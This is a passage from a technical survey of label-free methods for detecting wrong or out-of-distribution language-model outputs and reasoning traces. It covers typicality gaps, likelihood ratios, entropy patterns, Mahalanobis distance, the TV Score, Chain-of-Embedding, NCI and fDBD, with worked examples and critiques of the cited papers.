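At temperature 1, the average gap should be close to zero for almost any long text the model writes. Each gap has an expected value of zero given the text before it, so positive and negative gaps tend to cancel out. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a sampled text grows, its log-perplexity converges to the average entropy of its own next-token distributions. Information theorists call this kind of result an equipartition property.

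If every token in a text came from the distribution above, the standard deviation of a single gap would be 0.867. The standard deviation of the average gap over N tokens would be 0.867 ÷ √N, which is 0.027 for 1,000 tokens and 0.009 for 10,000. Real distributions change from token to token, but positive and negative gaps still cancel in the same way.

The proof does not require the text to be correct or well written. Mudireddy and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling only from the 100 most likely tokens, and measured the gap between log-perplexity and average entropy using probabilities adjusted for this restriction. The gap consistently stayed within two standard deviations, even though very long outputs could be repetitive and ungrammatical. For Llama, a magazine article and a passage by ChatGPT were several standard deviations more surprising than expected, while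 an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, which the model had apparently memorised, was several standard deviations more predictable. The gap may therefore help to identify a text's source, but it does not separate a model's wrong reasoning from its correct reasoning, because the model generated both.

There is also a limit on how many wrong traces can be atypical. Suppose 1% of a model's traces fall outside the expected range and 20% of its traces are wrong. Even if every trace outside the range is wrong, a detector that flags those traces would catch only 5% of the wrong ones.

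Perplexity can still differ between right and wrong traces, because average entropy varies between texts. A long typical trace will have a perplexity near 1.22 if its average entropy is 0.2, and near 1.82 if its average entropy is 0.6. If the model spreads its probability more widely when it is about to make a mistake, entropy will help find errors, but the gap subtracts it out.

### Comparing two models

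Another approach is to compare the probabilities that two models give the same text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a general-purpose base model and a version of it fine-tuned on a particular kind of text:

S(x) = p_base(x) ÷ p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio means that fine-tuning did not make the text much more probable, so the text is unlike the fine-tuning data. Any detector requires an assumption about abnormal data, and here the assumption is that such data resembles ordinary language, which the base model represents.

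Dividing by the second probability also removes much of the effect of length. Suppose a long, familiar document has a log-probability of −300 under the base model and −250 under the fine-tuned one, while a short, unfamiliar sentence has −30 and −33. Under the fine-tuned model alone, the document looks more suspicious because its total log-probability is lower. Subtracting the fine-tuned log-probability from the base one gives the log of the ratio, which is −50 for the document and +3 for the sentence, so the sentence is correctly ranked as more suspicious.

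Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to separate newsgroup posts, the familiar data, from much shorter film reviews. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, while the ratio had an AUROC of 100%. On spam text messages, however, the ratio did worse than likelihood, with an AUROC of 87% against 96%. Spammers misspell words deliberately, so their messages do not fit the assumption that abnormal data will be ordinary language.

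They also tested the ratio on MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath did needless arithmetic with percentages of states and answered 30. Scoring only the question often failed, with AUROCs of 21% and 13% on two of the three collections of non-mathematical questions. Computing the ratio from the probability of the model's answer given the question raised the AUROCs to 74% and 75%. With a model fine-tuned for law, this method reached only 39% and 13% on the same two collections, while scoring the answer without the question reached 91% and 89%.

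In all these tests, the labels recorded where a question came from, not whether the answer was right. Fine-tuning on verified solutions would make the ratio more relevant to detecting faulty reasoning, but it could still miss errors that resemble correct solutions, such as taking the plain average of the cyclist's two speeds.

### Entropy patterns in reasoning traces

Few studies have directly tested whether the typicality gap can detect wrong reasoning. *Trust The Typical* estimates typicality from embeddings, but uses it to find harmful prompts. Most of the relevant work from 2025 and 2026 on reasoning traces measures entropy instead, either how it changes during a trace or how evenly it is spread.

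One idea is that a model should become more certain as it approaches the answer. *ERR+* (2026) pooled traces from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and found that token entropy fell more sharply in the correct ones. Pooling makes this result hard to interpret, because easy problems contribute more of the correct traces. A model can also grow more certain of a wrong answer, so *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tested sixteen models on four datasets to see whether the probability of the true answer rises as the entropy over possible answers falls.

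*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also measures entropy over possible final answers after each step of 300 traces. The total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Whether entropy fell at every step was a better predictor. Of the traces with a steady fall, 69% were correct, compared with roughly half of the others (the paper's count gives 53%, but its odds ratio implies 47%). With either figure, a detector that flagged every trace without a steady fall would have an AUROC below 60%.

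Supervised detectors can combine several such features. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) trained classifiers on the pattern of uncertainty over a trace and reached an AUROC of 78.3% with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, compared with 70.2% for an earlier method. Using only the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 80.1% on that dataset. Uncertainty therefore carries information about errors, although these classifiers needed labelled answers to use it.

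A second line of work starts from the uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics, which holds that people spread information fairly evenly through what they say. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) asked whether good reasoning traces do the same. They averaged the token entropies in each step and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 within each trace. They measured global unevenness as the variance of the rescaled values, and local unevenness as the number of jumps between neighbouring steps that were more than three standard deviations from the average change.

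For example, a 20-step trace whose entropy falls by the same amount at each step has a variance of 0.092 and no large jumps. A flat trace with one spike in the middle has a variance of 0.048 and two large jumps, one up and one down. The rescaling discards the overall level of entropy, so a very confident trace and a very uncertain one can score the same.

The researchers generated five traces per question at a temperature of 0.6 and used each measure to choose one. These are the accuracies on two competitions, AIME and HMMT, both from 2025:

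| Model and competition | Average trace | Lowest entropy | Fewest jumps | Highest variance | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 40% | 48% | 53% | 52% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, HMMT | 24% | 24% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 33% | 34% | 39% | 37% | 27% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, HMMT | 20% | 19% | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 67% | 60% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
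| Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 43% | 43% | 48% | 47% | 41% |

Gwak and colleagues conclude that good traces are locally smooth but globally uneven. The evidence for smoothness is stronger than the evidence for unevenness. Across the twelve combinations of four benchmarks and three models, choosing the trace with the fewest jumps never did worse than the average trace, whereas choosing the one with the highest variance did worse in five. Many of the differences are small, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three percentage points. The experiment also compared attempts at the same question, which is easier than deciding whether a single trace is good enough to accept.

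The measures also depend on writing style. When the researchers told two of the models to explain their reasoning to a listener, the traces had fewer abrupt jumps and a higher variance. The researchers associate this pattern with correct answers, but accuracy fell by four percentage points for both models.

Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *The Density of Thought*, using average surprisal instead of entropy, on six models and 60 GSM8K problems. They conclude that correct traces are more even than wrong ones in ordinary fine-tuned models, and less even in models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But the model they cite for the first pattern shows the opposite. They define the difference as the variance of correct traces minus that of wrong ones, and this model's difference is +0.020, so its correct traces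 were less even, like those of the two imitation models (+0.013 and +0.014). Of the other three ordinary models, one had a difference of −0.029, and the two larger ones had differences of −0.003 and −0.001, which show almost no relationship.

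## Distance from reference examples

A detector can also use the hidden states from which the model computes its token probabilities. Similar texts tend to have similar hidden states, so the detector can store the hidden states of some reference examples and measure how far a new output's hidden states are from them.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, even when the reference examples vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If the reference vectors have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance of a vector x is

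D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix records how much the reference vectors vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. If the axes are uncorrelated, the formula just divides each squared difference by the variance along that axis and adds up the results. Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 100 and 1:

| Point | Straight-line distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
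|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 100/100 + 0/1 = 1 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0/100 + 25/1 = 25 | 5 |

The second point is half as far from the mean as the first but much more unusual, because it is five standard deviations away and the first is only one. Correlation also affects how unusual a point is. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in a straight line, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. In papers on language models, "Mahalanobis distance" usually means the squared distance, as it does in the scores below.

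Mahalanobis distance can work much better than straight-line distance. *Trust The Typical* compares the two on 10,000 embeddings (vectors from an embedding model) of safe text and 2,000 of toxic text. Straight-line distance from the mean of the safe embeddings had an AUROC of 73%, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94%.

If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then half the squared Mahalanobis distance equals the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. Mahalanobis distance is therefore a likelihood score for hidden states, and it shares the weakness illustrated by the all-heads sequence. The mean vector scores as the most normal, but samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near it. With 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of only about 45, so nearly all samples lie in a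 thin shell around the mean.

### Relative distance and selective generation

Ren and colleagues used this distance with their BBC-trained summariser. They fitted one Gaussian to the average hidden states of 10,000 training articles and another to those of the summaries that came with them. Some vectors are far from the BBC data only because they are unusual for any text, so they also fitted a background Gaussian to general web pages and subtracted the distance from that:

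relative distance = D² from the reference examples − D² from the background examples

Suppose two articles both have a squared distance of 40 from the BBC articles. If the first is 60 from the background web text and the second is 25, subtracting these gives relative distances of −20 and +15. The first is unusual but still closer to BBC news than to general web text, so the detector flags only the second as out-of-distribution. Dividing a base model's probability for a text by a fine-tuned model's uses the same idea.

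When the summariser received articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its perplexity had an AUROC of 42%, worse than guessing. The plain distance of the summary reached 94% and the relative distance 96%. For the distance of the article itself, subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC from 65% to 83%. The relative distance did less well on a translation model, where its AUROC for the output was only 36% on legal texts. Those texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test collection did, so they may not really have been out of distribution.

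A system does not have to refuse every unfamiliar input, because it may handle some of them well. Ren and colleagues proposed selective generation, in which the system withholds outputs it predicts will be poor. To test a score, they withheld the most suspicious 10% of outputs, then 20% and so on, and measured the average quality of the rest. For summaries, crowd workers rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and the ratings. A value of 1 means the score puts the summaries in the same order as the raters, and 0 means no relationship.

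| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance predicted quality better than perplexity across the four collections taken together, probably because it identified the collections that the model summarised badly. Among BBC articles, however, it had almost no predictive value. Perplexity was weak instead on summaries of casual dialogues, where its correlation with quality fell to 0.068. The two scores therefore complement each other, but the table also shows that a distance can predict quality well in a mixed test and still fail to separate good outputs from bad ones on familiar material.

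### Distances for single tokens

Averaging the hidden states before measuring the distance can also hide an anomaly. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and normal tokens have mean 0 and variance 1. If an output has two tokens, at +5 and −5, their average is 0, so the distance is 0. Measuring each token separately gives a squared distance of 25 for both.

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if withholding the most suspicious answers removes the worst ones first and 0 if it does no better than withholding at random. Distances based on the average hidden state scored close to zero or below on most of the eleven datasets. GSM8K was the exception, but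 even there they did no better than the probability of the whole answer.

Their own method measures the distance of each token at each layer and averages over the tokens. They also fit the mean and covariance only to tokens from good answers, which for GSM8K meant answers that were exactly right. This second change matters more for finding errors, and it raised the rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets, one of medical questions and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. The middle layers usually worked best, but the best layer depended on the task, so they combined the layers with a linear regression trained on labelled answers, which makes the final detector supervised.

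On GSM8K with Llama, the regression using relative distances reached 0.61, and adding the answer's probability raised this to 0.64. Probability alone scored 0.38 and perplexity 0.26. Distance can therefore help detect errors in mathematics, at least when the reference examples are correct answers to similar questions. But an ordinary classifier trained directly on the hidden states reached 0.60, so most of the improvement may have come from training on labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that their detectors did significantly worse on datasets left out of training.

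### Distance from neighbours

Using a single mean and covariance assumes that the reference examples form one cluster. *Rainproof* (2022), which tested detectors on translation models, calls this assumption flawed for text generation because the hidden states form several clusters. Suppose half the reference examples lie around −10 and half around +10, each group with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. A new point at 0 resembles none of the examples but has a distance of 0, the lowest possible, while a point in the middle of either group has a squared distance of about 1.

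One solution is to compare each new point with the reference examples nearest to it. *Trust The Typical* does this with four features that it takes from Forte, an earlier detector for images. For each reference point, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. For each new point, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new points. Then:

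- Precision is 1 if the new point lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new point, divided by k times the number of reference points.
- Recall is the share of reference points that lie inside the new point's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference point lies inside the new point's ball, and 0 otherwise.

In a one-dimensional example with k = 1, the reference points are at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the new points are at 1.5, 2.5, 9 and 9.5. Each reference ball has a radius of 1. The point at 1.5 lies inside the balls around 1 and 2, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4. Its own ball runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and contains two of the four reference points, so its recall is 2/4 and its coverage is 1. The point at 9 scores 0 on all four features. Recall and coverage depend partly on the other new points, so the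 same prompt can get different values in different batches.

*Trust The Typical* computes the four features in each of its three embedding models. It then fits a standard anomaly detector to the resulting twelve numbers, using only safe prompts. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, one version had AUROCs of 96% to 99%. The method did worse on subtler material in two other safety benchmarks, XSTest and BeaverTails, where the better of its two versions reached 68% and 73%, while a classifier trained on harmful text reached 84% and 85%. The safe and harmful prompts came from different datasets, so the detector may have been recognising the source as well as the harm.

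ReSCOPED, a detector that Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) introduce in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, applies the idea of typicality to hidden states more directly. It looks at the slope of the log-probability around a point:

T(x) = squared length of the slope at x ÷ curvature at x

The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, added up over all dimensions with the sign reversed. For a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, the slope at x is −x and the curvature is 100, so T is the squared length of x divided by 100. Typical points have a squared length near 100, so their T is near 1. The mean, which Mahalanobis distance scores as the least unusual point, has a T of 0, and a point with a squared length of 225 has a T of 2.25. The detector learns which values of T are common among reference examples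 and flags rare ones, whether high or low. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, so ReSCOPED estimates the slope with a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data.

Barkley and colleagues compared ReSCOPED with plain Mahalanobis distance on two language tests. In the first, the detectors had to spot requests whose purposes were absent from the reference set. In the second, they had to tell one collection of sentences from others. With the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), both detectors scored 86% on the first test, but on the second ReSCOPED scored 76% and Mahalanobis distance 94%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, both scored 90% on the first test and 95% on the second. The quality of the hidden states therefore seems to matter more than the choice of detector, and the more sophisticated ReSCOPED did not beat Mahalanobis distance on language with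 any of the Qwen3 models.

These experiments tested for unusual topics, foreign sources or harmful text. None checked whether reasoning was correct, so good results on them give little reason to expect a detector to find a wrong solution to an ordinary word problem.

### Why static distances fail in mathematics

Wang and colleagues found that distance is a poor way to identify even the topic of an output when the outputs are mathematical answers. The sum 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 come from different parts of mathematics, but both equal 4. Even different answers share most of their tokens, because nearly all consist of digits and a few symbols. In seven types of mathematical task, the answers contained 5,422 tokens on average but only 58 distinct ones, compared with 1,959 in translations of similar total length. The final hidden states of answers from different fields therefore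 cluster in the same small region, which they call "pattern collapse".

The questions are not much easier to separate. An embedding model gave "2+3+4=?" a cosine similarity of 0.65 with "8-0+9=?" but 0.83 with an algebraic expression full of powers of x and y (1 means the vectors point the same way). Wang and colleagues also used each of five fields from MATH, a collection of harder problems, as the reference set. In nearly half of the pairings, the question's Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of around 50%.

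Results also varied widely when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the worked solutions from MATH, even though reasoning traces contain many more words than bare answers and so might be expected to avoid the collapse. With geometry as the reference set, the AUROC for detecting solutions in counting and probability was 92%, but with the roles reversed it was 54%. One possible reason is that the counting and probability solutions are more widely spread, so their range covers the geometry solutions and extends well beyond them.

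### The TV Score

Wang and colleagues looked for the difference in how the hidden states move from layer to layer. Two outputs can end in the same place after taking different routes, and the trajectory volatility score, or TV Score, measures how unsteady a route is compared with those of reference examples:

1. At each layer, average the hidden states of all the output's tokens. Layer 0 is the set of token vectors that enters the first layer.
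2. At each layer, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance f of that average from the averages of the reference outputs at the same layer.
3. Take the absolute change in f between each pair of neighbouring layers.
4. Average these changes. With L layers above layer 0, the score is (|f₁ − f₀| + … + |f_L − f_(L−1)|) ÷ L.

The points in the first table show what one change looks like. If the average hidden state were (10, 0) at one layer and (0, 5) at the next, with the same mean and variances at both, f would go from 1 to 25 and the change would be 24. Here are three invented outputs from a model with four layers:

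| Output | f at layers 0 to 4 | Changes | TV Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 7, 6, 5 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.25 |
| B | 4, 6, 12, 3, 5 | 2, 6, 9, 2 | 4.75 |
| C | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Outputs A and B start and finish at the same distances from the reference examples, so a static score at the first or last layer could not distinguish them, but the TV Score flags B. The method can miss outputs like C, which is far from the reference examples at every layer but gets the lowest possible score because its distance never changes.

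The method also has an optional smoothing step, meant to reduce the effect of outlying layers. First-order smoothing replaces each layer's average with the difference between neighbouring layers, does the same for the reference examples, and computes the score from those differences. Higher orders take differences of differences. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code, because the printed smoothing formula uses the same layer in every term, which would always give zero, and the pseudocode averages the distances themselves instead of their changes. MultiArith, the reference dataset, has only 600 problems, while a hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no ordinary inverse, so the calculation needs an adjustment such as adding a small constant to each variance.

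### How well it recognised other datasets

For the main test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL (a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019) on 360 problems from MultiArith and kept the other 240 for testing. The solutions in these datasets were numbers, such as 40.0, with no working. Ten other datasets served as out-of-distribution data. The "far" group was the five fields from MATH, and the "near" group was GSM8K and four other sets of short word problems.

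Wang and colleagues first measured the size of the layer-to-layer changes in Llama2-7B, without using reference distances. The changes were small until about the 20th of the 32 layers, then grew. On MultiArith they shrank again within a few layers, which the researchers call "early stabilization", while on the other datasets they stayed fairly large. The researchers think that the model has largely finished reasoning about familiar problems by then, whereas on unfamiliar ones it is still unsettled and switches to some number more or less at random. The curves fit that explanation, but they only show the size of the changes. A model trained on MultiArith might also settle early because it has had practice producing that dataset's answers, whether or not it is reasoning about them.

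The TV Score beat all five earlier methods on average. The table gives AUROCs:

| Method | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 78.7% | 60.1% | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.6% | 52.3% | 66.2% | 63.5% |
| Perplexity | 85.6% | 59.4% | 80.8% | 73.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the question | 75.9% | 60.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% |
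| Mahalanobis distance of the answer | 74.9% | 44.5% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| TV Score | 98.8% | 92.6% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| TV Score, smoothed | 93.3% | 57.0% | 96.5% | 94.2% |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts switched off and combines the predictions. Smoothing helped GPT2-XL on the far datasets but made the score nearly useless for Llama2-7B on the near ones, even though the table shows the best of five smoothing orders.

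The unsmoothed score with Llama2-7B was less reliable on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, than its averages suggest. Its AUROC was 86%, but detecting 95% of the AddSub problems meant also flagging 83% of the MultiArith problems. At the same detection rate, its false positive rate across the near datasets was 28%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method.

Wang and colleagues also used one sample of problems to choose a threshold, then applied it to the remaining out-of-distribution problems. The TV Score flagged 95% of the far problems and 90% of the near ones. These figures do not count false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Choosing the threshold also required examples from the out-of-distribution dataset, which would not be available for unexpected questions.

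### A theorem that carries little weight

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why trajectories should work well in mathematics. According to the theorem, the volatilities of two outputs are more likely to differ if the outputs must end at the same point than if their endpoints can vary. The theorem assumes that the hidden states at different layers are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere in an unbounded space.

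Neither assumption holds for a language model. Each layer adds an update to the vector from the previous layer, so neighbouring hidden states are closely related. And no probability distribution can be uniform over an unbounded space, because regions of equal size would have equal probabilities, which would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one.

Even with more sensible assumptions, the comparison would mean little, because volatility is continuous and two outputs would ordinarily have different volatilities with probability 1 whether or not they shared an endpoint. The proof relies on the claim that Ax = −c has more solutions than Ax = 0, but the two solution sets are the same size. For example, the solutions of x − y = 0 and x − y = 3 form parallel lines. The theorem also doesn't establish whether familiar or unfamiliar problems should produce more movement. The case for the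 TV Score therefore depends entirely on the experiments.

### Recognising the dataset and finding the error

Those experiments mainly tested whether the detector can recognise the dataset, because the labels did not depend on whether answers were correct. Flagging a wrong answer to a MultiArith problem, for example, counted as a false alarm. A detector could have an AUROC of 99% on this test and only 50% for detecting errors within each dataset.

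In a second test, which they call quality estimation, Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each score and whether the model's output contained the right answer. With Llama2-7B, the TV Score had an average Kendall correlation of 0.16 for both the far and the near datasets, about twice that of the best earlier method. With GPT2-XL, it was 0.14 for the far datasets and 0.13 for the near ones. These correlations are low, and the matching rule was loose. If it worked on plain text, an output of 14 would count as right when the answer was 4.

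Each of Wang and colleagues' correlations came from a mixture of MultiArith and one other dataset. Suppose a model gets 80% of MultiArith right and 20% of an equally large foreign dataset. A detector that only recognises the dataset would have an AUROC of 80% for errors, although it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within either dataset. Ren and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.385 for their mixture and 0.053 for BBC articles alone, which shows how much mixing can matter. Wang and colleagues give only the mixed figures, so readers cannot tell how much of the correlation comes from recognising errors.

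They also tried multiple-choice questions, where even more questions share the same answer because the only options are the letters A to D. They took eight high-school subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and used each in turn as the reference set. In the main text they write that the TV Score outperformed all the traditional methods, but in the appendix they describe it as comparable to the Mahalanobis distance of the question, with an advantage when the subjects were closely related. Here too the task was to recognise the subject, which is often possible from the question alone.

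### Movement without a reference set

The same team came closer to detecting errors with Chain-of-Embedding, a score that needs no reference examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, again average the hidden states of the output's tokens at each layer and follow the average upwards. For each pair of neighbouring layers they measure M, the length of the change, and A, the angle between the two vectors. They then divide both by the corresponding value for the whole journey from layer 0 to the last layer. The first version of the score, CoE-R, is

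CoE-R = average over layers of (M ÷ M of the whole journey − A ÷ A of the whole journey)

Here a high score indicates that an answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a two-layer model starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 2), a straight-line distance of 2.24 and an angle of 90°. If the vector in between is (1, 1), the changes have lengths of 1 and 1.41 and angles of 45° each, so CoE-R is 0.04. If it is (3, 3), the angles stay the same but the lengths grow to 3.61 and 3.16, and CoE-R rises to 1.01 because the path between the same endpoints is longer.

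The researchers chose this direction after sorting Qwen2-7B's answers into right and wrong ones and finding that the right answers had, on average, longer paths and smaller angles. The researchers compare this to the idea in psychology that people reach correct answers through slow deliberation and wrong ones through quick intuition. They may have got the idea for the experiment from this analogy, but a longer path through a fixed number of layers involves no extra computation.

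If one of the two parts is unusually large, it can outweigh the other. The second version, CoE-C, avoids subtracting them by treating each change as an arrow with length M and direction A, averaging the arrows, and taking the length of the result. In the example, all the arrows point the same way, so CoE-C is their average length, 1.21 for the short path and 3.38 for the detour. Arrows with different directions partly cancel out, so CoE-C is lower when the angles vary from layer to layer. Large angles alone don't lower it, since 10° at every layer would give the same score as 60° at every layer. This differs from the pattern the researchers had observed, in which wrong answers had larger angles.

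Unlike the main test of the TV Score, the evaluation used the correctness of each answer. These are average AUROCs over seven models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters:

| Type of question | Best earlier method | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.1% | 69.4% | 75.2% |
| Reasoning | 55.2% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| Knowledge | 56.1% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Understanding | 59.3% | 66.5% | 65.0% |

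The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so this evidence is much more directly relevant to reasoning traces than the tests with bare numbers. Both versions did best on mathematics with the largest Qwen2 model, at 84%, but most of the other results are modest.

CoE-R also failed badly in one case, mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, where its AUROC was 38%, compared with 72% for perplexity and 77% for CoE-C. Path length alone reached 75%, so the angle term must have lowered CoE-R's score. Wang and colleagues recommend CoE-C as the more stable version. With Llama 3 8B, however, path length alone did slightly better on mathematics than either CoE-R or CoE-C.

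More movement makes an output more suspicious under the team's TV Score but more trustworthy under its other method, Chain-of-Embedding. The TV Score measures changes in distance from MultiArith in models trained to give bare answers, while Chain-of-Embedding measures the path itself in models that explain their reasoning, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Still, nobody can assume in advance which direction indicates an error in a new model. For Qwen1.5-7B's mathematics, reversing CoE-R would have raised its AUROC from 38% to 62%, but discovering that would have required labelled answers.

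## Distance from decision boundaries at the output layer

Chain-of-Embedding and the TV Score follow hidden states through the layers. A simpler option is to look only at the last step, where the output layer turns the final hidden state into logits. Liu and colleagues treat each choice of token as a classification and measure how clear-cut that choice is. They use two scores, NCI and fDBD, which Liu and another researcher had developed for image classifiers.

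### Closeness to the chosen token's vector

NCI stands for "neural collapse inspired". Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training data. The final hidden states of each class bunch together and, measured from the overall mean, point the same way as that class's weight vector. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, expected images from unfamiliar classes to line up less well, because the classifier had never trained on them. Applied to a language model, the score is

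NCI(z) = cosine of the angle between w and (z − μ) × length of w

Here z is the final hidden state, w is the weight vector of the token with the highest logit, and μ is the mean of the final hidden states in the training data. A low value suggests that the output may be unreliable. The image version also added a term for the length of z, since the hidden states of unfamiliar images tend to lie nearer the origin, but Liu and colleagues leave it out.

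The theory fits language models only loosely. Full collapse requires the training error to reach zero, which cannot happen when the same text can continue in several ways. It also requires the classes to be equally far apart, which takes almost as many dimensions as there are classes. In a language model the classes are tokens, and there are far more tokens than dimensions. Liu and Qin argue that image classifiers show the trend long before full collapse, but for language models the evidence comes from experiments.

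### Distance to the nearest alternatives

Each token has a region of hidden-state space where its logit is highest. The second score, fDBD (fast decision boundary based detector), measures how far z must move to reach another token's region. If this distance is small, the model was close to predicting a different token.

The exact distance is expensive to compute, because token c must beat every other token inside its region. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023), Liu and Qin relax this condition and require c to beat only the current favourite. The relaxed region contains the true one, so it cannot be further away:

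distance to the region of c ≥ |(w_top − w_c) · z + (b_top − b_c)| ÷ length of (w_top − w_c)

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The bound is exact for the nearest boundary, and the bound's error was below 1.5% on an image classifier.

Liu and Qin also found that hidden states far from the training mean lie further from the boundaries, whether the image is familiar or not. An unfamiliar image far from the mean can therefore look as safe as a familiar one close to it. Dividing by the distance from the mean corrects for this:

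fDBD(z) = average over k alternative tokens of [distance bound ÷ length of (z − μ)]

The image version averages the distances to the decision boundaries with all the other classes. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, it had an average AUROC of 94% for detecting images from other datasets, compared with 90% for the highest softmax probability. In a language model, most tokens in the vocabulary are irrelevant at any given point, and their boundaries are always far away. Liu and colleagues therefore use only the k tokens with the next-highest logits.

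### Replacing the training mean

In place of μ, which they cannot compute, Liu and colleagues use the point where the logits vary least. They argue that the mean of a well-trained classifier's hidden states should lie near this point of greatest indecision. The formula is

μ ≈ −(WᵀPW)⁺WᵀPb

Each row of W is a token's weight vector, b lists the biases, P subtracts the average logit from every logit, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Suppose three tokens have weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and only the first has a bias, which is 1. All three logits equal 0.5 at the point (−0.5, 0.5), so that point is the centre. Most current models have no bias here, so their centre is the origin.

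Liu and colleagues compared this substitute, the origin, with a mean computed from real data, using Llama 3.2 3B on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With the mean of the hidden states from CSQA's training questions, NCI had an AUROC of 62.8%, slightly below perplexity (63.2%). With the origin, which requires no reference data, it reached 66.1%. The test does not show that the origin is close to the mean of everything the model was trained on, because a mean from one dataset is a poor estimate of that mean.

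### A worked example

Take the same three tokens with no biases, so the centre is the origin, and two hidden states, (3, 1) and (2.1, 1.9). The first token is the favourite in both cases:

| | State (3, 1) | State (2.1, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3, 1, −3 | 2.1, 1.9, −2.1 |
| Probability of the favourite | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Length of the state | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| NCI | 3 ÷ 3.16 = 0.95 | 2.1 ÷ 2.83 = 0.74 |
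| Distance to the second token's boundary | 2 ÷ 1.41 = 1.41 | 0.2 ÷ 1.41 = 0.14 |
| fDBD, k = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| fDBD, both alternatives | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Both scores are lower for the second state, where the model is nearly undecided, but fDBD with k = 1 falls much more. Including the third token, which is unlikely in both states, narrows the difference. The third token also shows why the distance is only a lower bound. From (3, 1), the nearest point on the boundary between the first and third tokens is (0, 1), 3 units away. But the second token has the highest logit there, and the nearest point of the third token's region is the origin, 3.16 units away.

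Liu and colleagues average the scores over all output tokens, so a single wrong digit can go unnoticed in a long trace, as it can with perplexity.

### Results on reasoning questions

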